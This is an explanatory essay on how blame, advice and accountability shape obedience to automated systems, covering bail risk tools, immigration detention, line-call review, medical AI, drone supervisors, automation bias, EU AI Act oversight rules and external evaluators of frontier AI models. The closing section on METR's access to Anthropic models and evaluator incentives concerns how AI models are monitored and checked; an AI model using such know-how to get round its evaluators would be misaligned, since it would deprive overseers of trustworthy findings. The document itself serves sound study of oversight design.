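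A soldier could also object without refusing. Shulkitas proposes that officers who have a credible constitutional concern about a lawful order should put it in writing to their commander and send a copy to an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints inside the military. The commander still decides whether to go ahead. An inspector with many such letters could see a pattern of abuse even if each officer saw only a small part of it. As with the British written direction, the subordinate can obey while leaving a record of his objection. He should suffer less for objecting this way than for refusing, though commanders may still find ways to punish officers who write too many letters.

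Shulkitas recommends this only for lawful orders, and his officers would still have to refuse manifestly unlawful ones. A letter may also come too late when the order is to fire on a boat. Huber argues that before judging a service member who obeyed, we should ask whether he had a real chance to say no, which requires accurate facts, honest legal advice and room to speak up. His superiors control all three. A commander who gives the order also usually has more time to ask a lawyer than the soldier who has to fire. Vallini warns that courts that spend their limited resources on the lowest-ranking offenders may turn them into scapegoats and divert the threat of punishment from people who matter more.

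## Kentucky bail judges and the protection a recommendation gives

A soldier who trusts a promise of immunity has less reason to refuse an order. Advice can protect people in much the same way, even when they are free to ignore it. In June 2011, Kentucky began advising its judges to release most defendants before trial without requiring money bail, and the judges became much more lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright argues that they did so because the advice protected them from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say she had done what the state recommended.

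### Bail by telephone

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant and calculated a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, another pending case added 7 points and an earlier felony conviction added 1. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day the officer described the case by phone to a judge, who decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail.

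A bail decision can determine whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, a Kentucky man whom police arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The 2011 law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation about high-risk ones. It did not change how officers calculated the scores. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

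Following the advice would have meant releasing far more defendants without money bail. About 90 per cent of defendants were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had released only 32 per cent of all defendants this way. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

### Better predictions or cheaper mistakes

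Albright compared two theories of how such advice might work. In the first, the advice affects judges only because they learn from it how risky a defendant is. Kentucky's judges could already learn the risk level before the law, so under this theory the advice should have made no difference.

In the second theory, the advice reduces the blame a judge faces for mistakenly releasing a defendant. People can see the mistake when someone she released commits a crime or fails to appear in court, but nobody can tell whether a defendant she kept in jail would have behaved well outside. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature." This theory predicts more leniency toward low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but no change for high-risk ones.

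Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge counts setting money bail as a loss of 0.1, because she dislikes the thought of jailing someone needlessly, and misconduct by someone she released as a loss of 1. She will then waive money bail only if she thinks the chance of misconduct is below 10 per cent. If the advice removes 40 per cent of the blame, the loss from misconduct falls to 0.6, and she will waive money bail whenever she thinks the chance is below about 17 per cent, even though she hasn't changed her mind about how risky any defendant is.

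### How much cover it takes

Protection from blame can even lead someone to follow advice that she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose a judge wants to minimise blame and is 80 per cent sure the advice is wrong, and assume for now that people notice her mistakes whichever way she decides. Following the advice will fail with probability 0.8, and departing from it with probability 0.2. If any failure brings her one unit of blame, she expects 0.8 units from following and 0.2 from departing, so she departs. If she gets no blame for a failure after following the advice, she expects none from following and still 0.2 units from departing, so she follows.

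More generally, let v be the probability she gives to the advice being wrong, f the blame for a failure after following it and d the blame for a failure after departing from it. Leaving aside any credit for success, she follows the advice when

vf ≤ (1 − v)d.

Partial cover can be enough. A judge who is 60 per cent sure that the advice is wrong will still follow it if doing so removes at least a third of the blame. The share needed rises to three quarters for a judge who is 80 per cent sure, and to almost all of the blame for one who is 95 per cent sure. Any separate penalty for departing adds to the right-hand side of the condition. If f and d are equal, the advice gives no cover, and the condition becomes Van den Steen's condition for obedience with blame alone.

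Harsher criticism can therefore make a judge more willing to follow advice she disagrees with. If the blame for every uncovered failure doubles, the fully protected judge faces blame of 0.4 instead of 0.2 for departing from the advice, and still faces none for following it.

### What happened to bail decisions

Albright studied more than 130,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out because this would have changed the mix of defendants.

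The first method compared the change in decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, whom the advice covered, with the change for high-risk defendants. This comparison accounts for any general shift towards leniency in the summer of 2011, which would have benefited both groups. The share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the group covered by the advice. Judges had previously released 31 per cent of that group without money bail, so this was an increase of about 50 per cent.

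The second method compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is hardly different from someone with 14, but only the first got a recommendation of leniency. The two also had different risk labels, and defendants just above the line were more likely to have felony convictions. These differences existed before the law too, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in leniency from the later one. The table also shows results at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not.

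| Line between risk levels | Gap in lenient decisions before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (advice only below the line) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (same advice on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges released 16 per cent of defendants who had 14 points without requiring money bail. The difference of 6.2 percentage points at the upper line is about 40 per cent of that rate.

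However, the law also required judges and officers to discuss the risk level in their phone calls, which had previously been optional. Some judges may have become more lenient because they were hearing the levels for the first time. To correct for this, Albright used the lower line, where only the label could matter. The gap there was about 80 per cent as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases.

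In the other 20 per cent, the label might explain part of the change at the upper line. Judges used the labels 80 per cent of the time before the law, so if the labels caused the whole 6.5-point gap there in that period, the full effect of a label would be about 8.1 points. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, so the advice itself accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points of the change. This is how Albright reached the main result, that the advice made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases, those near the upper line.

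A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero, so a judge hardly needed a label to see that they were low risk. The share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

The range of 30 to 40 per cent allows for uncertainty about how strongly the risk label itself affected judges, but not for chance variation in the data. That variation may be large, because Albright had less than three months of decisions from before the law. The estimate has also changed since a March 2024 version, in which Albright put the effect on marginal cases at 50 per cent.

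### What judges may have been thinking

The decisions fit the theory that advice reduces the blame for mistakes, but Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected or received. Some anecdotes are suggestive. During New York's bail reforms, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed people, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

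The judges might have followed the advice for other reasons. They knew that a defendant was "moderate risk" but not how likely such people were to reoffend, so they may have inferred from the recommendation that moderate risk was lower than they had thought. This explanation is less plausible for misdemeanour defendants who scored zero. Judges may also have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it a nuisance to give a reason for departing from the recommendation. In the abstract of a later version, Albright is less specific about the cause and concludes only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions."

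Comparing judges who planned to run for re-election with those about to retire could test whether the advice worked by protecting judges from criticism. Kentucky elects its district judges, so criticism should matter more to those seeking re-election, and if the advice worked this way, they should have responded to it more strongly. A judge protected from criticism could still feel just as responsible for what a released defendant did, so the study does not show that the advice made judges feel less responsible.

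Judges were free to ignore the advice, and they often did. Even after the law, they required money bail from about half of the defendants for whom it recommended leniency. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), release rates among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. They rose by four points, from 63 to 67 per cent. Release rates rose much less than the use of lenient bail, probably in part because many of the defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway.

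### Whether judges are right to override the advice

A judge who is 80 per cent sure that the advice is wrong may be overconfident. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges also received recommendations from a risk tool. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and that nearly 70 per cent would have done at least as well by choosing at random.

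Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so the comparison does not penalise leniency. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct among those 80 with the misconduct expected if she had released the 80 whom the tool rated safest. They could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so they could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released. On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

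Protection from blame would probably have led most of these judges to more accurate decisions. But it might also have discouraged the 10 per cent who did better than the tool. In a survey, those judges put more weight on facts the tool lacked, such as defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. They were also less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed and tested only whether she had chosen the right people to release. The advice Kentucky's judges received was mainly about how many people to release, so these findings do not show whether the judges were wrong to resist it. Judges can agree about who is most dangerous and still disagree about how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

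The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues think these judges overreacted to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright points out that the judges may instead have feared more criticism for leniency after such a crime. Judges who have just seen such a case may find it hard to separate their concern about another crime from their fear of criticism.

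### Immigration officers who rarely overrode advice to detain

The American immigration agency, ICE, used a similar tool, but its officers could usually expect trouble only if they released someone. Until June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release recommendation. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent.

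Before the change, officers overrode the tool well over half the time when it recommended release, but almost never when it recommended detention. The condition for blame cover helps explain this. When the tool recommends detention, an officer who follows it makes no visible mistake (f is close to zero), while one who departs from it may release someone who commits a crime. When the tool recommends release, an officer who departs from it detains the person and so makes no visible mistake (d is close to zero). He then has no reason to follow the recommendation unless it removes nearly all the blame for a bad release or he minds detaining people.

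Officers also answered to supervisors, who became more likely to overrule their releases after the change. Hausman suggests that this lack of independence might explain why officers followed detention advice more closely than judges do. Being overruled is a small penalty for disobedience, and it applies even if the released person would have caused no trouble. The recommendation to detain was therefore closer to an order than Kentucky's was.

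It is hard to tell how much of the fall in releases came from the new recommendations, because the agency changed how it calculated flight risk at the same time. Officers may also have been responding to the government's wider policy. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) describes officers in the New York City area manipulating the tool to detain low-risk immigrants. If they already wanted to detain nearly everyone, they were using the tool's advice as a convenient reason rather than obeying it.

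### Tennis officials whom a machine could correct

In these cases, a machine gives its advice before anyone decides, whereas in professional tennis a machine called Hawk-Eye checked line calls after officials had made them. From 2006, players could challenge a call, and a screen in the stadium then showed where the ball had landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' initial calls in 109 matches without these challenges and 589 matches with them.

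Officials became more likely to call close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside it, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

Reversing a mistaken "in" call during a rally settles who won the point, but reversing a mistaken "out" call can lead to another argument. The "out" call has stopped play, so the umpire must judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay. Officials therefore seem to have shifted toward the mistake that was easier to correct, much as Kentucky's judges became more willing to risk the mistake that could come from following the state's recommendation.

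A wish to avoid being overruled cannot by itself explain why officials called more balls in, because mistaken "in" calls were more likely to be overturned. Among mistaken calls within 100 millimetres of the line, players' challenges corrected 34 per cent of the "in" calls but only 22 per cent of the "out" calls.

During matches, the officials also called more of the later close balls in after a challenge overturned an "out" call, and fewer in after a challenge overturned an "in" call. The first response was stronger, as one would expect if they particularly disliked the arguments that followed a mistaken "out" call.

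Almog and colleagues could not separate this explanation from others, such as embarrassment or learning from the machine. They also could not randomly assign which tournaments used challenges. When they compared only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The officials' behaviour shows that making people answer publicly for mistakes can change which mistakes they make without clearly changing how many. Within 100 millimetres of the line, their overall error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Nobody was giving the officials orders, so their behaviour was not obedience.

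### Doctors and the fear of liability

A doctor who gets advice from an AI system may worry about being sued whether or not she follows it. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that doctors change their behaviour when they perceive legal risks, and that they sometimes have to go against AI recommendations for a patient's sake. Albright quotes a school therapist who wondered how anyone could release a person whom an algorithm had rated high risk.

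Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor is 80 per cent sure a patient's scan is harmless, but an AI system recommends a biopsy. The doctor faces a penalty of 1, in complaints, for a needless biopsy and normally a penalty of 3 for missing a cancer. Her average penalty is 0.6 if she sends the patient home and 0.8 if she orders the biopsy, so she sends the patient home. But if the patient's lawyer could show that she had ignored a warning, the penalty for missing the cancer might be 10. Sending the patient home would then carry an average penalty of 2, so she orders the biopsy, even though the warning has not changed her opinion of the scan.

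The recommendation would have much less influence if the system classified the scan as harmless and the doctor suspected cancer. She could order a biopsy anyway, and few patients would sue her for being too careful. Doctors may therefore expect more blame for rejecting an AI system's warning than for rejecting its reassurance. Immigration officers could similarly expect more trouble for rejecting advice to detain someone than advice to release him.

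Recent evidence shows that doctors are worried and uncertain about liability when they use AI, but it does not show whether they expect more blame for rejecting AI advice than for following it. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* analysed 46 cases in which doctors sought advice from a national medicolegal service between March 2023 and February 2025. The doctors were unsure who was legally responsible when they used AI, but many of their questions were about administrative tools such as automated note-taking, which offer no diagnosis to accept or reject. According to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026), 80 per cent of American physicians now use AI professionally, and clear liability rules rank highest among the regulatory measures they consider essential for trusting it.

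Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* reports a warning that doctors are in a "no-win" position, because others expect them to rely on AI systems they can't see inside while holding them fully accountable for the results. If a doctor bears the full blame for any mistake whether or not she took the AI's advice, following the advice doesn't protect her from blame. She may still follow it because she thinks the system is more likely to be right than she is, but fear of blame gives her no reason to follow advice she believes is wrong.

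## People who supervise automated systems and how their roles are assigned

An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an automated system who can correct or stop it. Designers can decide which buttons she can press, so she may have much less choice than a doctor, who can usually choose another treatment after rejecting an AI system's advice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how such limits affect an overseer's sense of responsibility.

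### Drone supervisors with one option or several

The 274 participants each watched ten short videos filmed by a delivery drone. During each flight something went wrong, such as a camera failure, and six actions appeared on the screen. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the right action was still available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

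Participants with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than those in the other three groups. They also made the most accurate decisions, because their only working button was the correct one in nine out of ten flights.

Giving people who supervised a drone two options instead of six did not significantly change how responsible they felt or how accurate they were. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as they leave a meaningful choice. But accuracy improved only when participants had no choice left, and it is unclear why the drone would need a supervisor in that case.

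Participants who'd had a choice felt more responsible for the last crash than those who hadn't, even though nobody could have prevented it. They had picked an action and seen the drone crash, and they couldn't know that the other buttons would have failed too. An overseer may therefore feel responsible for an accident she couldn't have prevented.

The study measured how responsible participants felt but did not test obedience, which would have required knowing when they thought the AI system was wrong. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. If feeling less responsible made people more compliant, those with one option should have rejected it least often, but they rejected it most often, in about 3 per cent of decisions. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because rejecting everything couldn't save the drone, and people with one option were also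 the most likely to find their preferred action greyed out.

### Which kinds of accountability reduce errors

Overseers often go along with a machine because they have stopped checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks. Half had a computer aid that told them when to respond to events. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges never did.

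On six occasions the aid failed to report an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Overall, the aid still raised the number of correct responses from about 84 to about 89 out of 100. An overseer who ignored it would have done worse, so the aim is to get overseers to notice the few cases in which it is wrong.

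In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a test of whether accountability reduces automation bias. According to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, participants who had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall. The effect depended on what people were accountable for. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, note that the bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

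Professional pilots responded differently. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots in simulated flights did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This may be because careful pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Pilots also answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter can add little accountability.

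In a newer test by Kupfer and colleagues, people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some participants read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest got only general information. The warning about errors made people check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. Those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. Reading that one is responsible is a much weaker intervention than having to justify one's choices to somebody, and it gives no hint of what might be wrong with the system.

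Accountability helped in a simulated combat task with 52 students, described in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Participants made more errors with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time than with one that was right 80 per cent of the time, but accountability removed the difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment that runs until December 2027, may provide more evidence on the effect of accountability. It varies people's accountability for AI errors separately from their trust in the system.

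### Paying people to check

Checking takes effort, and this alone can make a sensible person accept advice she could improve on. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a model. Let a be the chance that the AI system is right, h the chance that the person would be right if she worked out the answer herself, e the cost of that effort, and s what she gains from a correct answer plus what she loses from a wrong one. Working it out raises her expected payoff by s(h − a) and costs her e, so she accepts the advice when

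e ≥ s(h − a).

A supervisor accepts the system's answer when the effort of working out her own outweighs what she expects to gain from it. This is Van den Steen's condition for obedience, with effort in place of the penalty for disobedience. If she would be right 80 per cent of the time, the system is right 70 per cent of the time and the effort costs her 5p, she accepts the system's answer when the stake is 20p, because she expects to gain only 2p from the work, but does the work when the stake is £1, because she expects to gain 10p.

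A larger stake should therefore reduce overreliance. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) supports this. Its participants used AI advice more appropriately when the framing of their pay put them under pressure.

An employer could also pay a bonus for the effort directly. The reviewer collects the bonus only when she is right, so at 80 per cent accuracy it would have to be 6.25p to cover 5p of effort. Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people who identified objects in distorted photographs. A comparison group earned 6p for every correct answer. The other two groups earned 3p for a correct answer, plus a bonus if they had worked it out themselves. The bonus was 3p on any photograph for one group, and 6p for the other, but only on photographs where the AI system had low confidence.

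The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved results, while the flat bonus encouraged people to chase the extra money and made them less accurate. A company that rewarded its reviewers for every independent decision could expect the same problem, since the reviewers would spend time on cases the system handles better.

Financial incentives may not remove every reason people go along with a machine. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) propose that people also conform to algorithms because their workplace treats the algorithms as legitimate. An employee who sees the system as the company's official view may hesitate to contradict it even when she loses nothing by checking.

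### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her more than five seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly at fault, but Uber had given one person the job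 of staying alert in a car that drove itself almost all the time.

Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish points out that the autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that hospitals may repeat the pattern by having a nurse check a chatbot's advice and then blaming her when she misses a dangerous recommendation.

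Experiments suggest that people hold a human more responsible for a harmful mistake when her partner is a machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, asked about 1,800 people to imagine a bank's lending team that had made such a mistake. The team was either two employees or one employee and an AI system, and the story didn't reveal which member had caused the mistake. Across four studies, participants gave the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when her partner was an AI system, even when they imagined being that employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that the system has less autonomy than a person.

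The evidence on how much people blame the machine is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

An employee who expects to be blamed for an automated system's errors, even ones she could do little to prevent, might check its output more carefully because she can't pass the blame on. But if checking would not help her find the errors, she can only refuse to approve anything risky, or approve everything and hope nothing goes wrong.

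### Blame for missed harm and blame for needless stops

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system controls the pumps at a waterworks. A fault that the overseer misses would cause £1 million of damage, and a needless stop would cost £10,000. Stopping the pumps is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 1 per cent.

If a missed fault brings the overseer 100 units of blame and a needless stop brings her 1, she will apply the same threshold. If managers blame her only for missed faults, she loses nothing by stopping the pumps every time a needle flickers. If managers complain about every needless stop but trace only one missed fault in a hundred to her, she expects one unit of blame for either mistake. She will then let the pumps run until a fault seems more likely than not.

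The amount of blame matters as well as the ratio between the two kinds. If stopping the pumps also means an awkward phone call, which she would accept 1 unit of blame to avoid, her threshold rises only to about 2 per cent. But if the company divides all its blame by ten, the same phone call raises the threshold to about 11 per cent. An overseer who faces very little blame may leave the pumps running because she is reluctant to bother anyone.

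Judging her by results would also punish good decisions. Stopping is well worth it when the risk of a fault is 2 per cent, but 49 times out of 50 there will be no fault. The company should ask whether the warning signs justified the stop when she made it, which is a form of process accountability that leaves room for judgement.

Giving overseers a stake in a system's commercial success affects their decisions quite differently from holding them answerable for harm they miss. Suppose an overseer at a bank will get a £5,000 bonus if its lending software runs without interruption until the end of the year. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is wrongly rejecting qualified applicants. If she stops it, she is certain to lose the bonus. If she lets it run, she loses the bonus only if bias comes to light, so her expected loss is at most £1,000, and she lets it run.

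If she would lose a further £30,000 for ignoring a harm she had reason to suspect, letting it run would cost her £7,000 on average, and she would stop it. In both cases the bank could say that she has a personal stake in the outcome. The bonus gives her a reason to catch failures that would embarrass the bank, but not failures that applicants never discover.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

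Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use such systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the systems, keep their logs for at least six months, and suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

Under the Act as originally written, most of these duties would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

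For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is important because two officers who look at the same screen together may each assume that the other has checked. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

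These articles cover in some detail what overseers must be able to do, but not how an employer should judge an overseer who misses a harm or stops a system needlessly. A bank could train its reviewers well, give them a stop button and still tie their bonuses to the number of loans they process.

In 2022 Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. The policies can then make a poor system look acceptable, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks every decision. If the system fails, the agency can blame that official. Green proposed that agencies first be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and that the public then be able to review both.

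Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* raises a similar worry that oversight may become "a procedural checkpoint" where nobody can exercise real judgement. The experiments on accountability show that oversight can improve under the right conditions, so Green's objection doesn't justify abandoning oversight everywhere. An agency can test its overseers before relying on them by giving them cases with known errors. If they miss most of the errors, the agency shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

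### Matching responsibility to the role

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. They add that several people may share oversight, such as a radiologist who corrects a single AI-generated report and a developer who watches for a gradual decline in accuracy. Each person needs a clear task. The table shows one way an organisation might divide responsibility among four roles.

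| Role | What the organisation needs | What the holder should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the system's decisions | Obedience, except to plainly harmful instructions | Doing the task properly and reporting obvious errors |
| Reviews each decision | Independent judgement | Accuracy, including both wrong approvals and wrong rejections |
| Can stop the system | Independent judgement when something seems wrong | Missed harm and needless stops, in light of what she knew |
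| Evaluates the system from outside | Independent findings | Whether the report is accurate and candid |

A warehouse worker who loads parcels in the order routing software specifies has the first role. If she rearranged them, the driver might not find the right parcel at each stop. She should not lose pay when deliveries are late, because that would give her a reason to depart from any loading order she thought mistaken. This recommendation is an inference from Van den Steen's model and the survey of salespeople, neither of which involved automated systems.

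A worker in this role needs little power or extra time, but she does need a way to report faults. She also needs protection if she refuses to do something plainly dangerous, much as a soldier may refuse a manifestly unlawful order. The drone supervisors who had only one option were close to this role, whatever their title. An employer who gives a worker only one option should take responsibility for the result.

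### Reviewing each decision

A loan officer who must approve every recommendation from an AI system has a harder job, because the bank wants her to agree when the system is right, which is most of the time, and to notice when it is wrong. The 2000 experiment by Skitka and her colleagues supports making her justify her decisions and answer for their accuracy. Kupfer's experiment supports telling her what kinds of error to expect, and suggests that a line about responsibility in her contract will achieve little.

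She also needs enough time. If she has 200 applications to review in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do only 48, and the bank must either hire more reviewers or choose which cases to send her. Holstein's results suggest concentrating her effort on cases where the system is least confident, although a system can also be wrong when it is confident.

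*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a person who follows a system without looking at readily available evidence against it from one who sees that evidence and follows the system anyway. The first may be negligent. But a reviewer who had two minutes per file, or whose screen didn't show the relevant document, had no readily available evidence to neglect. Blaming her would be unfair and would probably not make her more accurate.

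Overrides are easy to count, so managers tend to examine those and leave approvals alone, which makes approval the safe choice for reviewers. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend auditing cases in which reviewers agreed with the system, to check whether they approve everything automatically. They also want reviewers to be able to override the system without harming their careers. A bank could add test applications with known errors, as airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. These recommendations are sensible inferences, but the experiments described here did not test them.

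The reviewer should answer to someone who has no preference between approval and rejection. Tetlock's work suggests that she will otherwise adjust her decisions to what that person wants, and the manager who bought the software probably wants it to look successful.

### Stopping the system

The person with the stop button spends most of her time watching the system work properly. She needs the authority to stop it without asking permission, and protection from punishment if a reasonable stop turns out to be unnecessary. In Tilker's small study of observers, the experimenter gave some of them both responsibility for the learner and the final say. The study offers limited experimental support for giving the same person responsibility and authority.

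A supervisor's authority to overrule an automated system is of little use if she has no time to exercise it. Cummings describes how American Patriot missile crews in the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision to fire. The displays were confusing and often wrong, the crews were poorly trained, and the missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Blaming the crews more would not have given them more time. A designer who can't allow enough time could make the system hold fire unless someone approves, though in a real attack that delay might also get people killed.

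Cummings also suggests that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that makes people feel distant from the harm they cause. This would make someone feel less responsible even if her employer held her fully accountable.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills that oversight requires, because the overseer no longer practises the work. The effect would be worst in rare emergencies, when she most needs those skills. Regular periods of manual work and drills with simulated faults would probably help. They would also show the employer whether she can still recognise a fault, which years without a problem cannot show.

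### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluators assess a system but don't operate it or decide whether to use it. METR, a nonprofit, does this for several AI developers, checking their models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

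These terms give METR's staff much of what an evaluator needs. Inside access lets them look for problems that Anthropic has not thought to mention, and because Anthropic has no veto, it can't suppress a conclusion it dislikes. They must still follow some instructions, such as keeping certain information secret, but those instructions should not affect what they find.

Redactions could still hide the evidence that matters most. METR has dealt with this by telling readers about the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report says so. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers tried to indicate which of their conclusions drew on evidence the public could not see. METR (2026)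 also published its original review alongside the updated one, with an account of the differences, so readers can see where its opinion changed.

An evaluator should answer for mistakes in its reasoning and for leaving out evidence that matters. If people blamed METR whenever a model it had assessed later caused harm, but never for a false alarm, METR would have a reason to warn about every model, and readers would learn very little from its warnings. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has the opposite incentive, because the developer may not invite it back after a harsh report. A stake in the developer's profits would strengthen that incentive. These points are inferences from how incentives work elsewhere, since METR's new terms are too recent to have produced much of a record.

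The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because METR, unlike a bank regulator, has no legal power to order changes. If its staff concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, they could publish a warning, but Anthropic or a government would have to stop the model's use.
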